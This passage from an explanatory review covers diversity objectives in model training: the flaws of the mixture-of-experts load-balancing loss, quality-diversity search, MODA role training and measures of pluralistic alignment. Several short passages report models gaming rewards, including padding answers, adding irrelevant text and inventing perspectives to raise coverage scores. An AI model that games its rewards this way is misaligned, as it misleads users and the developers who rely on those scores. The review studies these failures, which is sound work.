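| Tokens | Probability of expert 1 | Probability of expert 2 | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tokens | 1.0 | 0.0 | Expert 1 |
| Four tokens | 0.4 | 0.6 | Expert 2 |

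Expert 1 gets two of the six tokens and expert 2 gets four, so the values of f are 1/3 and 2/3. Expert 1's average probability is (2 × 1.0 + 4 × 0.4) / 6, which is 0.6, and expert 2's is 0.4. The loss is therefore

L = 2 × (1/3 × 0.6 + 2/3 × 0.4) = 14/15

or about 0.93. With three tokens for each expert and the same average probabilities, L would be exactly 1. The uneven split has the lower loss, so by this measure it is better.

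This happens because expert 1 has most of the probability but receives few tokens. Its probability is 100% on two tokens and slightly below expert 2's on the other four, so expert 2 receives two-thirds of the tokens with only 40% of the total probability. Tao and colleagues call this pattern token gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts so that a party wins more seats than its votes would suggest.

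Rewriting the formula shows when the loss is misleading:

L = 1 + N Σ (f − 1/N)(P − 1/N)

Each term is an expert's deviation from equal use times its deviation from equal probability. If the heavily used experts have above-average probabilities, the sum is positive and L is above 1, as developers intend, but if they have below-average probabilities, the sum is negative and L falls below 1. If every expert has the same average probability, L is 1 no matter how unevenly the experts are used.

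With two experts, it is possible to find the split that scores best. Let x be the share of tokens that go to the less busy expert. The loss is lowest when that expert has a probability close to 1 on the tokens it wins and just under 0.5 on the tokens it loses. Its average probability is then close to (1 + x) / 2, and the formula gives

L = 1 − x + 2x²

An even split, with x = 0.5, gives a loss of 1. The minimum loss is 7/8, at x = 0.25, where one expert gets three times as many tokens as the other. The problem is far worse with more experts. In a layer with 64 experts, the loss can approach 0.08 while 48 of them receive no tokens.

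Calculating the loss over a larger batch lets experts specialise, but it doesn't fix this flaw, because the formula is the same for any set of tokens.

### The same failure in a training run

The six-token example shows only that such a pattern is possible. As training moves probability towards expert 1, that expert could start to win the four tokens it narrowly lost, which would correct the balance. Tao and colleagues therefore examined a real training run of a model with 48 layers and 64 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer. Each token used four experts, and the loss balanced each sequence separately.

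The run started with a coefficient of 0.05. The researchers started a second branch with a coefficient of 0.005 from a checkpoint at step 17,000, before the trouble began. The table compares medians from the first thousand steps after the split with medians from step 24,000 onwards. The balancing loss is the sum over 47 layers, so equal use of the experts would give 47. The imbalance is the busiest expert's load divided by the average load, in the worst layer and on the worst chip.

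| | Early | Late | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coefficient 0.05** | | | |
| Load-balancing loss | 46.864 | 41.278 | −11.9% |
| Worst-case imbalance | 2.748 | 6.317 | +129.9% |
| Language-modelling loss | 2.473 | 2.523 | +2.0% |
| **Coefficient 0.005** | | | |
| Load-balancing loss | about 47 | about 47 | stable |
| Worst-case imbalance | 2.655 | 2.544 | −4.2% |
| Language-modelling loss | 2.469 | 2.358 | −4.5% |

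With the stronger constraint, the load across experts became much less even and the model got worse at predicting text, even though the quantity meant to measure balance improved. The median imbalance rose in all 47 layers. With a constraint a tenth as strong, the load stayed more even and the model kept improving.

Training moved in this direction because doing so lowered the total objective. At a coefficient of 0.05, the load-balancing loss initially contributed 0.05 × 46.864, or 2.34, almost as much as the language-modelling loss. Its later fall reduced the total by 0.28, while the rise in the language-modelling loss added only 0.05. At a coefficient of 0.005, the same fall in the load-balancing loss would have reduced the total by less than 0.03, too little to offset the rise in the language-modelling loss.

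This is one comparison on one model, so it doesn't show how common the failure is. The logs also lack the matching values of f and P needed to prove that token gerrymandering was the cause. But they do show that the load-balancing loss can fall without the load becoming more even.

### Choosing the strength and checking the result

A coefficient of only 0.05, applied over 47 layers, made balancing nearly half of the objective. The same coefficient can have a different effect in other software, depending on how the program sums or averages the loss over layers and batches. Comparing the balancing loss's total weighted contribution with the language-modelling loss is more informative than looking at the coefficient alone.

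Raising the coefficient can make an uneven load worse. Jin and colleagues tried coefficients of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.50 in a model that used 10 of 768 experts, with a learning rate more than twice its normal peak. The language-modelling loss was about 2.01 with the lowest coefficient and about 2.45 with the highest, where the average overload exceeded 50. With both of the higher coefficients, at least one expert in every layer stopped receiving tokens, and the runs ended early. If raising the coefficient doesn't quickly improve the actual counts, a developer should lower it or try a bias-based method.

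Recording the counts takes little compute. Tao and colleagues recommend tracking the load of the busiest expert, the number of experts that receive no tokens and the load on each chip, along with f and P for the same layer and tokens. A loss below 1 in any layer is also a warning that use is unequal, since equal use always gives exactly 1. The run with the higher coefficient ended with an average loss of 0.88 per layer. To choose between two strengths, a developer can repeat this comparison by running both from the same checkpoint for a few thousand steps.

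Developers balance the load because they want all the experts to be useful, but even a perfect balance doesn't guarantee that. Teng and colleagues took a model trained with the load-balancing loss and sent each token to experts in the middle of the router's ranking instead of the top ones. The language-modelling loss rose from 3.19 to 7.25. Some of this rise is expected, because a specialist should do badly on tokens outside its speciality. But when they changed the training to give more weight to the experts with the highest losses, the loss after misrouting fell to 7.07, and a larger model trained this way scored 0.677 on the seven tests instead of 0.663.

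### How far the findings apply to outputs

All these experiments measured how models use their internal parts. A model could use all its experts equally and still give everyone the same answer to a question, and none of the experiments tested whether a balanced model gives more varied answers, expresses a wider range of values or is more honest.

The findings apply to constraints on outputs only by analogy. Requiring every small batch to use all the experts resembles requiring every answer to include all the views on a question, when balancing the views across many answers might be enough. The run in which the load-balancing loss fell resembles the cases in which models earned diversity rewards by adding irrelevant text. Researchers would have to test separately whether a wider scope or a lower coefficient also helps with outputs.

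Diversity is harder to measure in a model's outputs than in its use of experts, which suggests that developers should be more careful with outputs. The target for experts is usually an equal share of tokens, and a program can count every token. But someone has to choose the target for jokes or opinions, and embeddings or a second model can only estimate how close the outputs are to it. A constraint on outputs that fails in the same way would therefore be harder to detect.

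## Searching for many good solutions instead of one

Diversity bonuses and quality gates in ordinary reward training change how likely a model is to give each answer. Quality-diversity search, the archive method mentioned at the start, instead puts the constraint on a collection of solutions, in which each candidate competes only with others of its kind. It comes from evolutionary computation, in which a program repeatedly makes changed copies of existing solutions and keeps some of them.

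### Why aiming at the goal can fail

In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. The harder of their two mazes had dead ends near the goal, and the real route first led away from it. The obvious way to select networks, by how close the robot ended up to the goal, therefore favoured those that stayed in a dead end over those that left it but finished farther from the goal.

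Their alternative, novelty search, scores each network by the average distance between the place where its robot stopped and the nearest few places where other robots stopped. Those other robots come from the current population and an archive of earlier robots that were unusual in their time. Once many robots have stopped in the same dead end, a network whose robot stops there scores almost nothing. Distance to the goal doesn't affect the score, and the program checks whether a robot has reached the goal only to determine when to end the search.

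| | Selecting for closeness to the goal | Selecting for novelty | Selecting at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, runs solved | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Medium maze, average networks tried | 56,334 | 18,274 | – |
| Hard maze, runs solved | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard maze without two outer walls | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | – |

On the hard maze, selecting for closeness to the goal was no better than selecting at random. Novelty search failed too when two walls were removed (last row), because robots could wander into open space, where every stopping place was new but the networks learned nothing about the maze. Text is even less constrained, because a model can always produce new nonsense, so a search for good writing needs some measure of quality.

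### The MAP-Elites algorithm

A single contest for quality brings back the original problem. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, borrow a comparison from Lehman and Stanley: if butterflies and bacteria have to race against bears and badgers, the race won't produce the fastest butterfly. Their algorithm, MAP-Elites, holds a separate contest for each kind:

1. The user chooses a measure of quality and one or more features, called descriptors, and divides each descriptor into ranges or categories. Each combination is a cell in a grid.
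2. The program generates some starting solutions, measures them and puts the best one for each cell into the grid.
3. It picks an occupied cell at random and makes a changed copy of the solution there.
4. It measures the copy's quality and its descriptors, which determine the copy's cell.
5. If that cell is empty or its occupant scores lower, the copy takes the cell. Otherwise the program discards the copy.
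6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 until the budget runs out, then returns the whole grid.

Suppose the descriptors are a story's tone (light or dark) and its ending (happy or tragic), and a judge scores quality out of 10. The search starts from a light story with a happy ending, which scores 6, and a dark story with a tragic ending, which scores 5. Five attempts might go like this.

| Attempt | Parent | New story | Score | Result |
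|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light, happy (6) | Light, happy | 7 | Replaces the 6 |
| 2 | Dark, tragic (5) | Dark, happy | 3 | Fills an empty cell |
| 3 | Light, happy (7) | Light, happy | 6 | Discarded |
| 4 | Dark, happy (3) | Light, tragic | 4 | Fills an empty cell |
| 5 | Light, tragic (4) | Dark, tragic | 8 | Replaces the 5 |

The grid now holds four stories:

| | Happy ending | Tragic ending |
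|---|---|---|
| Light tone | 7 | 4 |
| Dark tone | 3 | 8 |

A search that kept only its best story would have discarded the dark tragedy at the start, because the light story scored higher, at 6. It would then have produced the story that scored 7 and stopped improving. The story that scored 8 descends from that tragedy through two weak stories, which would also have been discarded if they had competed against all the others.

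This example is invented, but real searches behave similarly. Mouret and Clune evolved networks to recognise patterns on an eight-pixel retina, and sorted them into a grid by the length of their connections and how modular they were. Most networks in the grid had parents from nearby cells, but their lineages often crossed many regions. MAP-Elites also found a better single network than an evolutionary search that selected only for performance. The retina problem was already known to mislead that kind of search, so the result may not hold for easier problems.

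The dark story with a happy ending scores only 3. MAP-Elites keeps the best solution found for each cell, even if it is poor, so a user who wants four publishable stories still has to set a minimum score. An empty cell doesn't show that a combination is impossible, because the search may have missed it.

### Stories and poems scored by a language model

A program can measure a robot's weight and speed, but someone has to judge how good a story is and which cell it belongs in. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) uses a language model to make both judgements, and also has a model write each new text from examples in the archive. In one set of experiments, the stories were about a spy and a politician, and were arranged from romance to horror and from happy to tragic endings.

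Another experiment used GPT-4 to write, classify and score poems in a grid of five forms and five tones. The usual measure of such a grid is the QD score, which adds up the best score in each cell and counts empty cells as zero. With 25 cells and a top score of 10 in each, the maximum was 250. After 200 attempts, the archive search had a QD score of 130, compared with 99 for rewriting the same starting poem each time and 76 for just asking for poems. The archive search still left some cells empty, including some for limericks.

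The simpler method of picking a form and tone at random and asking GPT-4 for a poem of that kind did about as well as the best version of the archive search. Mouret and Clune had pointed out that MAP-Elites is unnecessary when it is possible to go straight to a chosen cell. A user can do that with poems by asking for a dark limerick, whereas an engineer can't get the fastest robot of a given height and weight just by specifying them. A developer should therefore try naming the cells in the prompt first, and run a search only if the results are poor or if good solutions take many revisions. Archives like these can also widen the coverage of safety tests.

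In the experiments with stories and with opinion pieces about vegetables, people rated the texts without knowing which method had produced them. They scored quality out of 5. The human QD score is higher when a set has good texts in each category the raters recognised.

| Method | Human QD score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| Archive search | 0.77 | 3.9 |
| Same three hand-written examples in every prompt | 0.77 | 4.1 |
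| Search that keeps only the highest-scoring texts | 0.65 | 3.5 |

The archive search clearly beat the search for quality alone, but not the fixed prompt, which needed no search. The raters were the researchers and some of their colleagues, and they read only five texts from each run.

### When the judge is wrong

Human ratings generally rose with the language model's scores, but among texts that the model scored between 0.995 and 1, the two were unrelated. An archive search is especially vulnerable to errors in the top scores because it keeps the highest-scoring text found for each cell. If a judge wrongly gives top marks to one bad text in a hundred, a cell that receives 50 bad texts has a 39% chance of getting at least one of these mistakes, and a cell that receives 200 has an 87% chance. The mistake stays until another text scores higher, so more searching can make a cell worse.

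The problem was worse when the researchers replaced the language model judge with embedding distances. They scored each opinion piece by how close its embedding was to that of a short description of the task, and the winning texts nearly repeated the description. Across four versions of the search, people rated these texts 1.3 to 2.3 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 to 4.3 with the language model judge.

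A judge can also put a good text in the wrong cell. The language model's choice of category matched a human rater's 73% of the time, as often as two human raters agreed with each other. If the model labels a cheerful ending as tragic, a comedy that scores 9 can replace a real tragedy that scores 7. Before relying on a finished grid, a developer should have people check the quality and category of its texts, especially those with nearly perfect scores.

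### Choosing the descriptors

Even a perfect judge can't ensure a kind of variety that the grid leaves out. If the grid covers only tone and ending, every story could still have the same narrator. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* used a descriptor for whether the spy or the politician was the hero. The stories varied as requested, but many focused on the hero and neglected how the two characters dealt with each other, which most writers would want to include.

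An irrelevant descriptor causes a different problem, because it spreads the same attempts over more cells. Two hundred attempts at filling 25 cells average eight per cell. If the developer adds word count as a descriptor, divided into ten ranges, there are 250 cells and an average of less than one attempt for each. The archive may then hold ten versions of the same story at ten lengths, and a count of filled cells will make this look like a success.

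Separating the right behaviours matters more than precision when choosing how to describe behaviour. Lehman and Stanley tested several descriptions of a robot's behaviour on the hard maze. When they divided the maze into 16 squares and recorded only the square where the robot stopped, novelty search still worked, though it needed about three times as many attempts. When they recorded only the robot's distance from the goal, novelty search solved the maze in 11 of 40 runs. Distance alone doesn't distinguish between robots on opposite sides of the goal, so it can hide the places the search needs to pass through.

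Recording the robot's position 200 times on its way through the maze, instead of once at the end, did not significantly slow the search. Lehman and Stanley think the extra detail did little harm because their networks started small and could produce only simple behaviour at first. A language model can write complicated text from the beginning, so it probably lacks this protection.

Descriptors for programs have the same problem. *RankEvolve* (2026), which evolves search-engine algorithms, sorts programs by length and by how many edits separate them from the rest of the population. Both are easy to compute, but renaming variables and adding comments could move a program to another cell without changing what it does. *EliteReplay* (2026) uses quality-diversity search to preserve different correct solutions during reinforcement learning. For database queries, it guards against such surface changes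 by having a language model label each solution's strategy, with instructions to describe the structure of the computation and "never wording or formatting".

A language model can also suggest descriptors, but according to *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026), it is easier to get one that seems relevant than one that both drives exploration and produces variety useful for the task. A practical check is to take pairs of solutions from neighbouring cells and ask whether a user would want both. If the answer is usually no, the descriptor should be dropped.

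### Searching for better programs

Much recent work uses these ideas to find one excellent program, and variety is only a means to that end. In systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a language model rewrites existing programs, ordinary code scores the results, and some of the better programs go into the next prompt. Because code does the scoring, a program's score is much harder to dispute than a story's.

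In *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested whether an elaborate archive helps. They compared 30 search procedures on three mathematical problems, one of which was packing circles, using four models with 3 to 120 billion parameters. Every procedure could generate the same number of programs for a given model and problem, and the study generated more than 3.1 million in total. The baseline always asked the model to change the best program so far, which is the kind of search that MAP-Elites is supposed to improve on.

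No procedure was reliably best across the 12 pairings. Choosing from a larger set of top programs brought no significant gain by itself, and occasionally going back to any earlier program helped in some pairings but hurt in others. Versions of OpenEvolve, an open-source system that combines MAP-Elites with several separate populations, generally did worse than simpler procedures. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) reports that a simple search that kept only the best program so far broke ten circle-packing records for $28.

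In *LEVI*, Tanveer (2026) reached the opposite conclusion on problems such as scheduling database transactions. His system starts from several deliberately different programs, including weak ones, and uses their measured features to lay out the archive's cells. It had the best score on six of seven problems and cost 3.3 to 6.7 times less than earlier systems' published runs. It also sends about 90% of the rewriting to a small, cheap model, so the saving can't be attributed to the archive alone.

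These results give little reason to use MAP-Elites by default when only the best program matters. Gupta and colleagues found that early progress predicted the final score, so they started several procedures, stopped the weak ones and gave the remaining budget to the others. This worked better than committing to one procedure picked at random. But they scored only the best program from each run, so their result isn't evidence against archives when users want the whole collection.

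### Diversity above a floor

A developer who wants a small set of good solutions can do without a grid. Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, train several policies (rules for choosing actions) at once and solve

maximise Diversity(π₁, …, πₙ), subject to v(πᵢ) ≥ α v\* for every policy

Here v(πᵢ) is the average reward that policy πᵢ earns, v\* is the best achievable reward and α is the fraction of v\* that every policy must reach. The first policy is trained for reward alone, to estimate v\*. Diversity depends on how much each policy's average behaviour (such as the positions and speeds of a simulated body's joints) differs from that of the most similar other policy.

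During training, each policy receives its diversity reward plus μ times the task reward. The algorithm raises μ while the policy's task performance is below the floor and lowers it once performance is above the floor, so the developer sets α but doesn't have to choose μ by hand.

With a fixed weight, by contrast, a small change in the weight can move the result from one extreme to the other. Suppose reward and diversity both run from 0 to 1 and always add up to 1. With a weight of 0.51 on reward and 0.49 on diversity, the best choice is all reward and no diversity, and swapping the weights reverses this. No weight makes a reward of 0.9 and a diversity of 0.1 the single best choice, but a floor of 0.9 on reward does. Zahavy and colleagues saw similar jumps when they tried fixed weights in a simulation, whereas the results changed smoothly when they varied α.

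With α at 0.9, ten policies trained to keep a two-legged body upright learned, between them, to stand on both legs, on either leg, with legs spread and while stamping. The researchers then changed the body or its surroundings, gave each policy ten trials and kept the best policy. After large changes, that policy earned 1.5 to 2 times as much reward as a single policy trained without diversity. After small changes, there was little difference. The benefit depends on having time to test all ten policies.

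Zahavy and colleagues also tried a version with a target distance between policies. The diversity reward shrinks to zero as two policies approach that distance and turns into a penalty beyond it. This keeps the policies from spreading too far apart, as they could if the reward always favoured greater distance.

### Numbered roles and a threshold for each prompt

A floor at 90% of the best reward doesn't suit a language model, because the scores from a reward model have no natural zero and vary from prompt to prompt. MODA, a training method that *Forty Shades of Blue* introduced in September 2026, sets a separate threshold for each prompt. The starting model writes five answers, a reward model scores them, and the threshold is

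τ = lowest score + α × (highest score − average score)

If the five scores are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 and α is 0.5, the threshold is 3.5. This is a fairly low bar, because an answer that scores 4 passes even though the starting model's average is 5.

In training, the model answers each prompt six times, with an instruction such as "You are role 3" that gives the role a number but no personality. Every answer earns a reward for quality, and those above the threshold also earn one for their embedding distance from the nearest of the other five. The reward uses the nearest answer because average distance would also be high for two tight groups of answers that are far apart. Answers are penalised for excessive length, switching languages and faulty formatting.

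The developer ends up with one model that gives varied answers when it is given role numbers and an ordinary answer when it isn't, so a request for a date of birth need not produce six different dates. The table compares MODA with DivPO, which trains a model to prefer rare good answers to common poor ones. All three versions start from Qwen3-8B. Diversity is the embedding distance between answers to open-ended requests like those Jiang and colleagues collected, and creative quality is the score on a separate benchmark.

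| | Diversity | Creative quality | Average on seven general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without written reasoning** | | | |
| Before training | 0.13 | 4.58 | 62.9% |
| DivPO | 0.27 | 4.87 | 66.2% |
| MODA | 0.48 | 5.47 | 73.2% |
| **With written reasoning** | | | |
| Before training | 0.14 | 4.90 | 75.8% |
| DivPO | 0.20 | 5.06 | 71.7% |
| MODA | 0.91 | 3.39 | 76.8% |

Without written reasoning, MODA improved every score in the table. More than four-fifths of its gain on the general tests came from two of them, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA, where the starting model did unusually badly. With written reasoning, diversity rose much further, but creative quality fell by almost a third and accuracy on school maths fell from 90.3% to 83.9%. The threshold reduces the risk of trading quality for variety but doesn't remove it.

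The results were much worse without a threshold. A model trained only for diversity gave the most varied answers, but its accuracy fell sharply when it used the roles. Adding the two rewards with a fixed weight of 1 increased diversity modestly, while weights of 10 and 100 increased it greatly but reduced accuracy.

MODA also inherits the reward model's biases. Another model, GLM-4-9B, learned to open its answers with needless preambles such as "As a model...", which the reward model didn't penalise. GLM-4-9B's creative quality fell from 4.14 to about 2.7, and removing the preambles raised it only to 3.3.

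One prompt asked for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books. In six samples the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* every time, while MODA's six roles named six different books. Four of them were *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. These apparently counted as different books in the embeddings, but a reader would notice the new pattern of titles containing "night", and might also doubt that a recent crime novel like *The Night Fire* often appears in such lists.

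## Giving several views in an answer without false balance

MODA's roles vary the output across samples, which suits a request for a book. But a person who asks whether voting should be compulsory usually reads only one answer, and won't learn from it that people disagree unless it includes opposing views. Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to make models reflect such disagreement. Its main risk is false balance, which means presenting an established finding and its rejection as equally credible.

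### Three kinds of pluralism

Taylor Sorensen and colleagues set out three kinds of pluralism in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024). Wu and Bodhwani's survey of 70 works, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), illustrates them with the question "Should the city expand car-free streets?" In this invented example, 50% of people want a broad expansion, 30% want an expansion with exemptions, and 20% want to keep current access.

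| Kind | What the model has to do | What a test compares |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Set out all three positions in one answer | The positions in the answer with those people support |
| Steerable | Follow a stated perspective, such as priority for people with limited mobility | The answer with that perspective |
| Distributional | Favour the three positions in 50%, 30% and 20% of its answers | The model's shares with the population's |

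A model can achieve one kind of pluralism and fail at another. An essay on all three positions is pluralistic in the Overton sense but useless for simulating a survey. A model that picks one position at random, in proportion to how many people hold it, suits a survey but doesn't help a resident who wants to understand the dispute. Overton pluralism therefore fits requests for information, and steerable pluralism fits requests to argue one side, such as in a speech.

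Each kind also needs a named population. Wu and Bodhwani describe two groups of equal size, in which 80% and 20% of people choose option A. A model that swaps the two groups' shares still gets the overall share right, at 50%, but misrepresents both groups. A model that closely matches the overall distribution can also omit a view. If people split 70%, 20% and 10% and the model gives 70%, 30% and 0%, the total variation distance is only 0.1, but the model never gives the answer that 10% of people chose.

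Overton pluralism is the least studied of the three kinds of pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani found 29 studies with a clear objective and a clearly defined human population, and only four dealt with Overton pluralism.

### How a majority takes over the reward

Ordinary preference training learns one reward for all raters. Suppose that 70% of raters prefer an answer in favour of car-free streets and 30% prefer one against. In the usual reward model, a 70% share of choices corresponds to a difference in score of log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. If the reference model gives both answers equally often and β is 0.1, the optimum makes the majority's answer

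exp(0.85 / 0.1) ≈ 4,800

times as likely as the other. A view that nearly a third of raters prefer then appears about once in 4,800 answers. Real training may stop short of this, but the direction matches the fall in diversity on value questions in Olmo 3.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) makes the general argument that a single reward favours majority preferences, and proposes maximising the satisfaction of the least satisfied group instead. Suppose a one-sided answer scores 1 with a 70% majority and 0 with the minority, while an answer that explains both sides scores 0.6 with everyone. The one-sided answer has the higher average score, 0.7 to 0.6, but the balanced answer wins under the proposed method because its lowest group score is 0.6 rather than 0.

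But a vague answer that nobody much dislikes could also score 0.6 with everyone without representing any view. Wu and Bodhwani warn against assuming that a gain for the worst-off group preserves the range of disagreement, so a developer has to measure that range separately.

### Coverage and validity

For Overton pluralism, Wu and Bodhwani give two formulas:

coverage = |M ∩ H| / |H|

validity = |M ∩ H| / |M|

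H is the set of views that people in the chosen population support, M is the set of views in the model's answer, and vertical bars denote the number of views in a set. M ∩ H is the set of views in both, matched by meaning rather than wording.

Suppose people hold four views on car-free streets, and a model lists five views, three of which match theirs. Its coverage is 3/4, or 75%, and its validity is 3/5, or 60%.

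| Answer | Views listed | Supported views among them | Coverage | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 5 | 3 | 75% | 60% |
| A careful answer | 3 | 3 | 75% | 100% |
| A long list of guesses | 12 | 4 | 100% | 33% |

A reward for coverage alone ranks the long list first and gives the careful answer no credit for leaving out the two unsupported views. Adding a view can raise coverage but can't lower it. Even a guess with a 5% chance of matching the missing fourth view raises expected coverage by 1.25 percentage points, so training would favour making the guess, even though an invented view misinforms the reader about what people think.

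Rewarding validity alone has the opposite fault, since a model can reach 100% by giving only the most obvious view. The program also has to merge paraphrases before it calculates validity, because repetition can distort the score. If the model in the example stated each of its three supported views twice, and the program counted all eight statements, validity would rise from 60% to 75% without any new views.

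Gaps in H also affect both measures. If the survey missed a view that some residents sincerely hold, a model that includes that view scores lower on validity.

### Asking people whether an answer represents them

*MaxMin-RLHF* and most similar methods came without a direct test of whether they improve the representation of views, according to Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*. Their benchmark, OvertonBench, gets both the views and the judgements from people. It used 60 questions on politics, religion, family and other matters of value, and 1,208 participants chosen to resemble the US population. Each participant did three things for each of three questions:

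1. They wrote a short statement of their own view.
2. They rated how well answers from eight models represented that view, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully).
3. They voted on at least ten statements by other participants.

An algorithm grouped people who voted alike, and each group counts as one viewpoint. A model's answer covers a viewpoint if the group's average rating is at least 4. The OvertonScore is the average share of viewpoints covered, and a second version weights each viewpoint by the size of its group. On a question about gun control, there were six groups. An answer that covered only two of them, with 61% and 5% of participants, would score 0.33 unweighted and 0.66 weighted.

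The eight models averaged 0.39, covering about two viewpoints in five, and DeepSeek V3 scored highest. A model that covered exactly one viewpoint per question would have scored 0.17, and all eight models' successes combined would have scored 0.69. The weighted average was 0.48, below the 0.52 that a model would earn by satisfying only the largest group on every question.

Part of the shortfall may come from the strict standard. An answer can describe a view accurately in one sentence without making the people who hold it feel mostly represented. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also suggest that ratings vary more within large groups, which makes the threshold harder to reach. The score does not measure validity, so an invented view lowers a model's score only if it puts readers off.

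The researchers then compared coverage with political slant, using an earlier study in which people judged which of two answers leaned further towards one US party. Across seven models and 15 questions, the models with higher coverage tended to look more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and neutrality. OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest coverage, and the earlier study had ranked it second for slant. One explanation is that a bland centrist answer looks neutral because it leaves out most of what people think. But with only seven models, a correlation at least this strong would appear about 36% of the time even if coverage and neutrality were unrelated, so the trade-off is still a hypothesis.

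Surveys are slow, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict the participants' ratings. They report a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human results, but that test replaced human ratings with predictions for only one of the eight models at a time. Ranking all eight by predicted scores gives a correlation of only about 0.26 with the human ranking, mainly because Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first in the predictions and seventh in the human ratings. Developers can use such predictions for a rough check during training, but they need human ratings for the final comparison.

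### Training a model to cover more views

Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, train small models to list several perspectives and then summarise them, without the user having to ask. They first fine-tune the model on 16,000 examples in this format. Reinforcement learning with GRPO follows, and each answer can earn three rewards:

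- up to 1.5 for coverage, the share of reference perspectives that the answer matches;
- up to 0.3 for uniqueness, the share of listed perspectives that remain after merging near-duplicates;
- up to 0.2 for following the format.

An embedding model trained for this purpose checks the matches. It masks words that repeat the question, because these make unrelated perspectives look similar. A listed perspective and a reference match only if each is the other's closest partner and their similarity exceeds a threshold. The program then removes both, so one sentence can't count for several references. On situations with five reference perspectives, the trained model scored 54.6 with this rule and 39.4 without it.

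Those scores come from a language model that estimates how strongly an answer implies each reference perspective. The table gives averages for the researchers' own test and for a version of OvertonBench with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge.

| Model | Own test | OvertonBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, asked for several views | 27.2 | 0.326 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, after the training | 46.7 | 0.359 |
| Qwen3-8B, asked for several views | 27.3 | 0.337 |
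| Qwen3-8B, after the training | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, asked for several views | 34.0 | 0.421 |
| GPT-5.4, asked for several views | 39.2 | 0.441 |

The trained three-billion-parameter model beat GPT-OSS-20B by 37% on the researchers' own test and also beat GPT-5.4, but it scored below both on OvertonBench. The training data and the researchers' test come from the same collection, so the model probably learned which values tend to appear in that collection and how they are worded. Training also beat prompting the same model on OvertonBench, but the gain was much smaller for the three-billion-parameter model.

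The reference perspectives also only approximate what people support. A language model wrote them and people reviewed them, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the perspectives may favour the values of majority groups.

Without the uniqueness reward, answers kept getting longer after about 20 training steps, but coverage did not improve. Fu and colleagues describe this as reward hacking. Adding the uniqueness reward stopped the lengthening and raised the share of distinct perspectives from about 90% to 98%. But giving it the same weight as coverage lowered the score on situations with five perspectives from 54.6 to 43.7.

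However, a high uniqueness score doesn't mean the perspectives are valid. If an answer has five distinct perspectives, three of which match references, adding two invented ones that differ from the rest leaves coverage and uniqueness unchanged but lowers validity from 60% to 43%. If the original list contained a near-duplicate, adding an invented perspective would raise the reward, because a larger share of the list would be distinct. Developers who use this method should therefore penalise unsupported perspectives, and have people check some of them in case the reference list is incomplete.

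### Disputed values and settled facts

Even a perfect match with what people believe can be the wrong target. Sorensen and colleagues, quoted by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. The second condition works for questions of values, such as whether a city should favour pedestrians over drivers. The answer depends on what residents care about, so wide support is a good reason to include a position. But if a fifth of a population wrongly believed that a vaccine caused a disease, the same condition would count that belief as reasonable.

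Many questions combine both kinds of issue. An answer to "Should schools require vaccination?" can set out the disagreement about how to weigh parental choice against the protection of other children. It should give the evidence on vaccine safety as it stands. It can also report that some people reject this evidence, but it shouldn't present the rejection as equally well supported. Where the evidence is mixed, the answer should cover the competing explanations and weigh them by the evidence, not by their popularity. A rule to give several views on everything would require diversity even where the facts rule it out, as happened with Gemini's pictures of German soldiers.

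Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, found no retreat into false balance when users voiced doubt about climate change, vaccine safety or evolution. The study covered 135,000 single replies from three open-weight models of seven to eight billion parameters, with the user's tone ranging from neutral to strongly sceptical. On climate change, Llama roughly tripled its use of phrases that assert the scientific consensus. Qwen asserted it somewhat more often, in a softer tone, and Mistral hardly changed.

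Cheon did find weaknesses. Llama rebutted myths more firmly when faced with scepticism about climate change, but less firmly when faced with scepticism about vaccines. When the pressure grew over five turns, Llama corrected myths more firmly but stated established facts less firmly. These were ordinary small models, so the experiment doesn't show how a model would behave after training that rewards it for covering several views.

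In February 2025, researchers asked five chatbots 50 health questions each, and half of the answers were problematic, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*. In scoring the answers, the researchers paid particular attention to false balance between scientific and unscientific claims, but they also counted inaccurate or incomplete answers as problematic. They had written the questions to draw out bad advice, which probably raised the figure. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition. The chatbots gave few caveats, so excessive hedging was not the main fault.

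Models can also give one-sided answers to questions that call for balance. In *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026), models told to answer yes or no mostly did so, and on matters of opinion they tended to pick arguments for their own answer and ignore the rest. But on LGBT rights and abortion, they often avoided a plain yes or no and gave a balanced reply. Whether a model balances its answer may therefore depend more on the topic and the instructions than on whether the question is settled.

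### What developers count as even-handed

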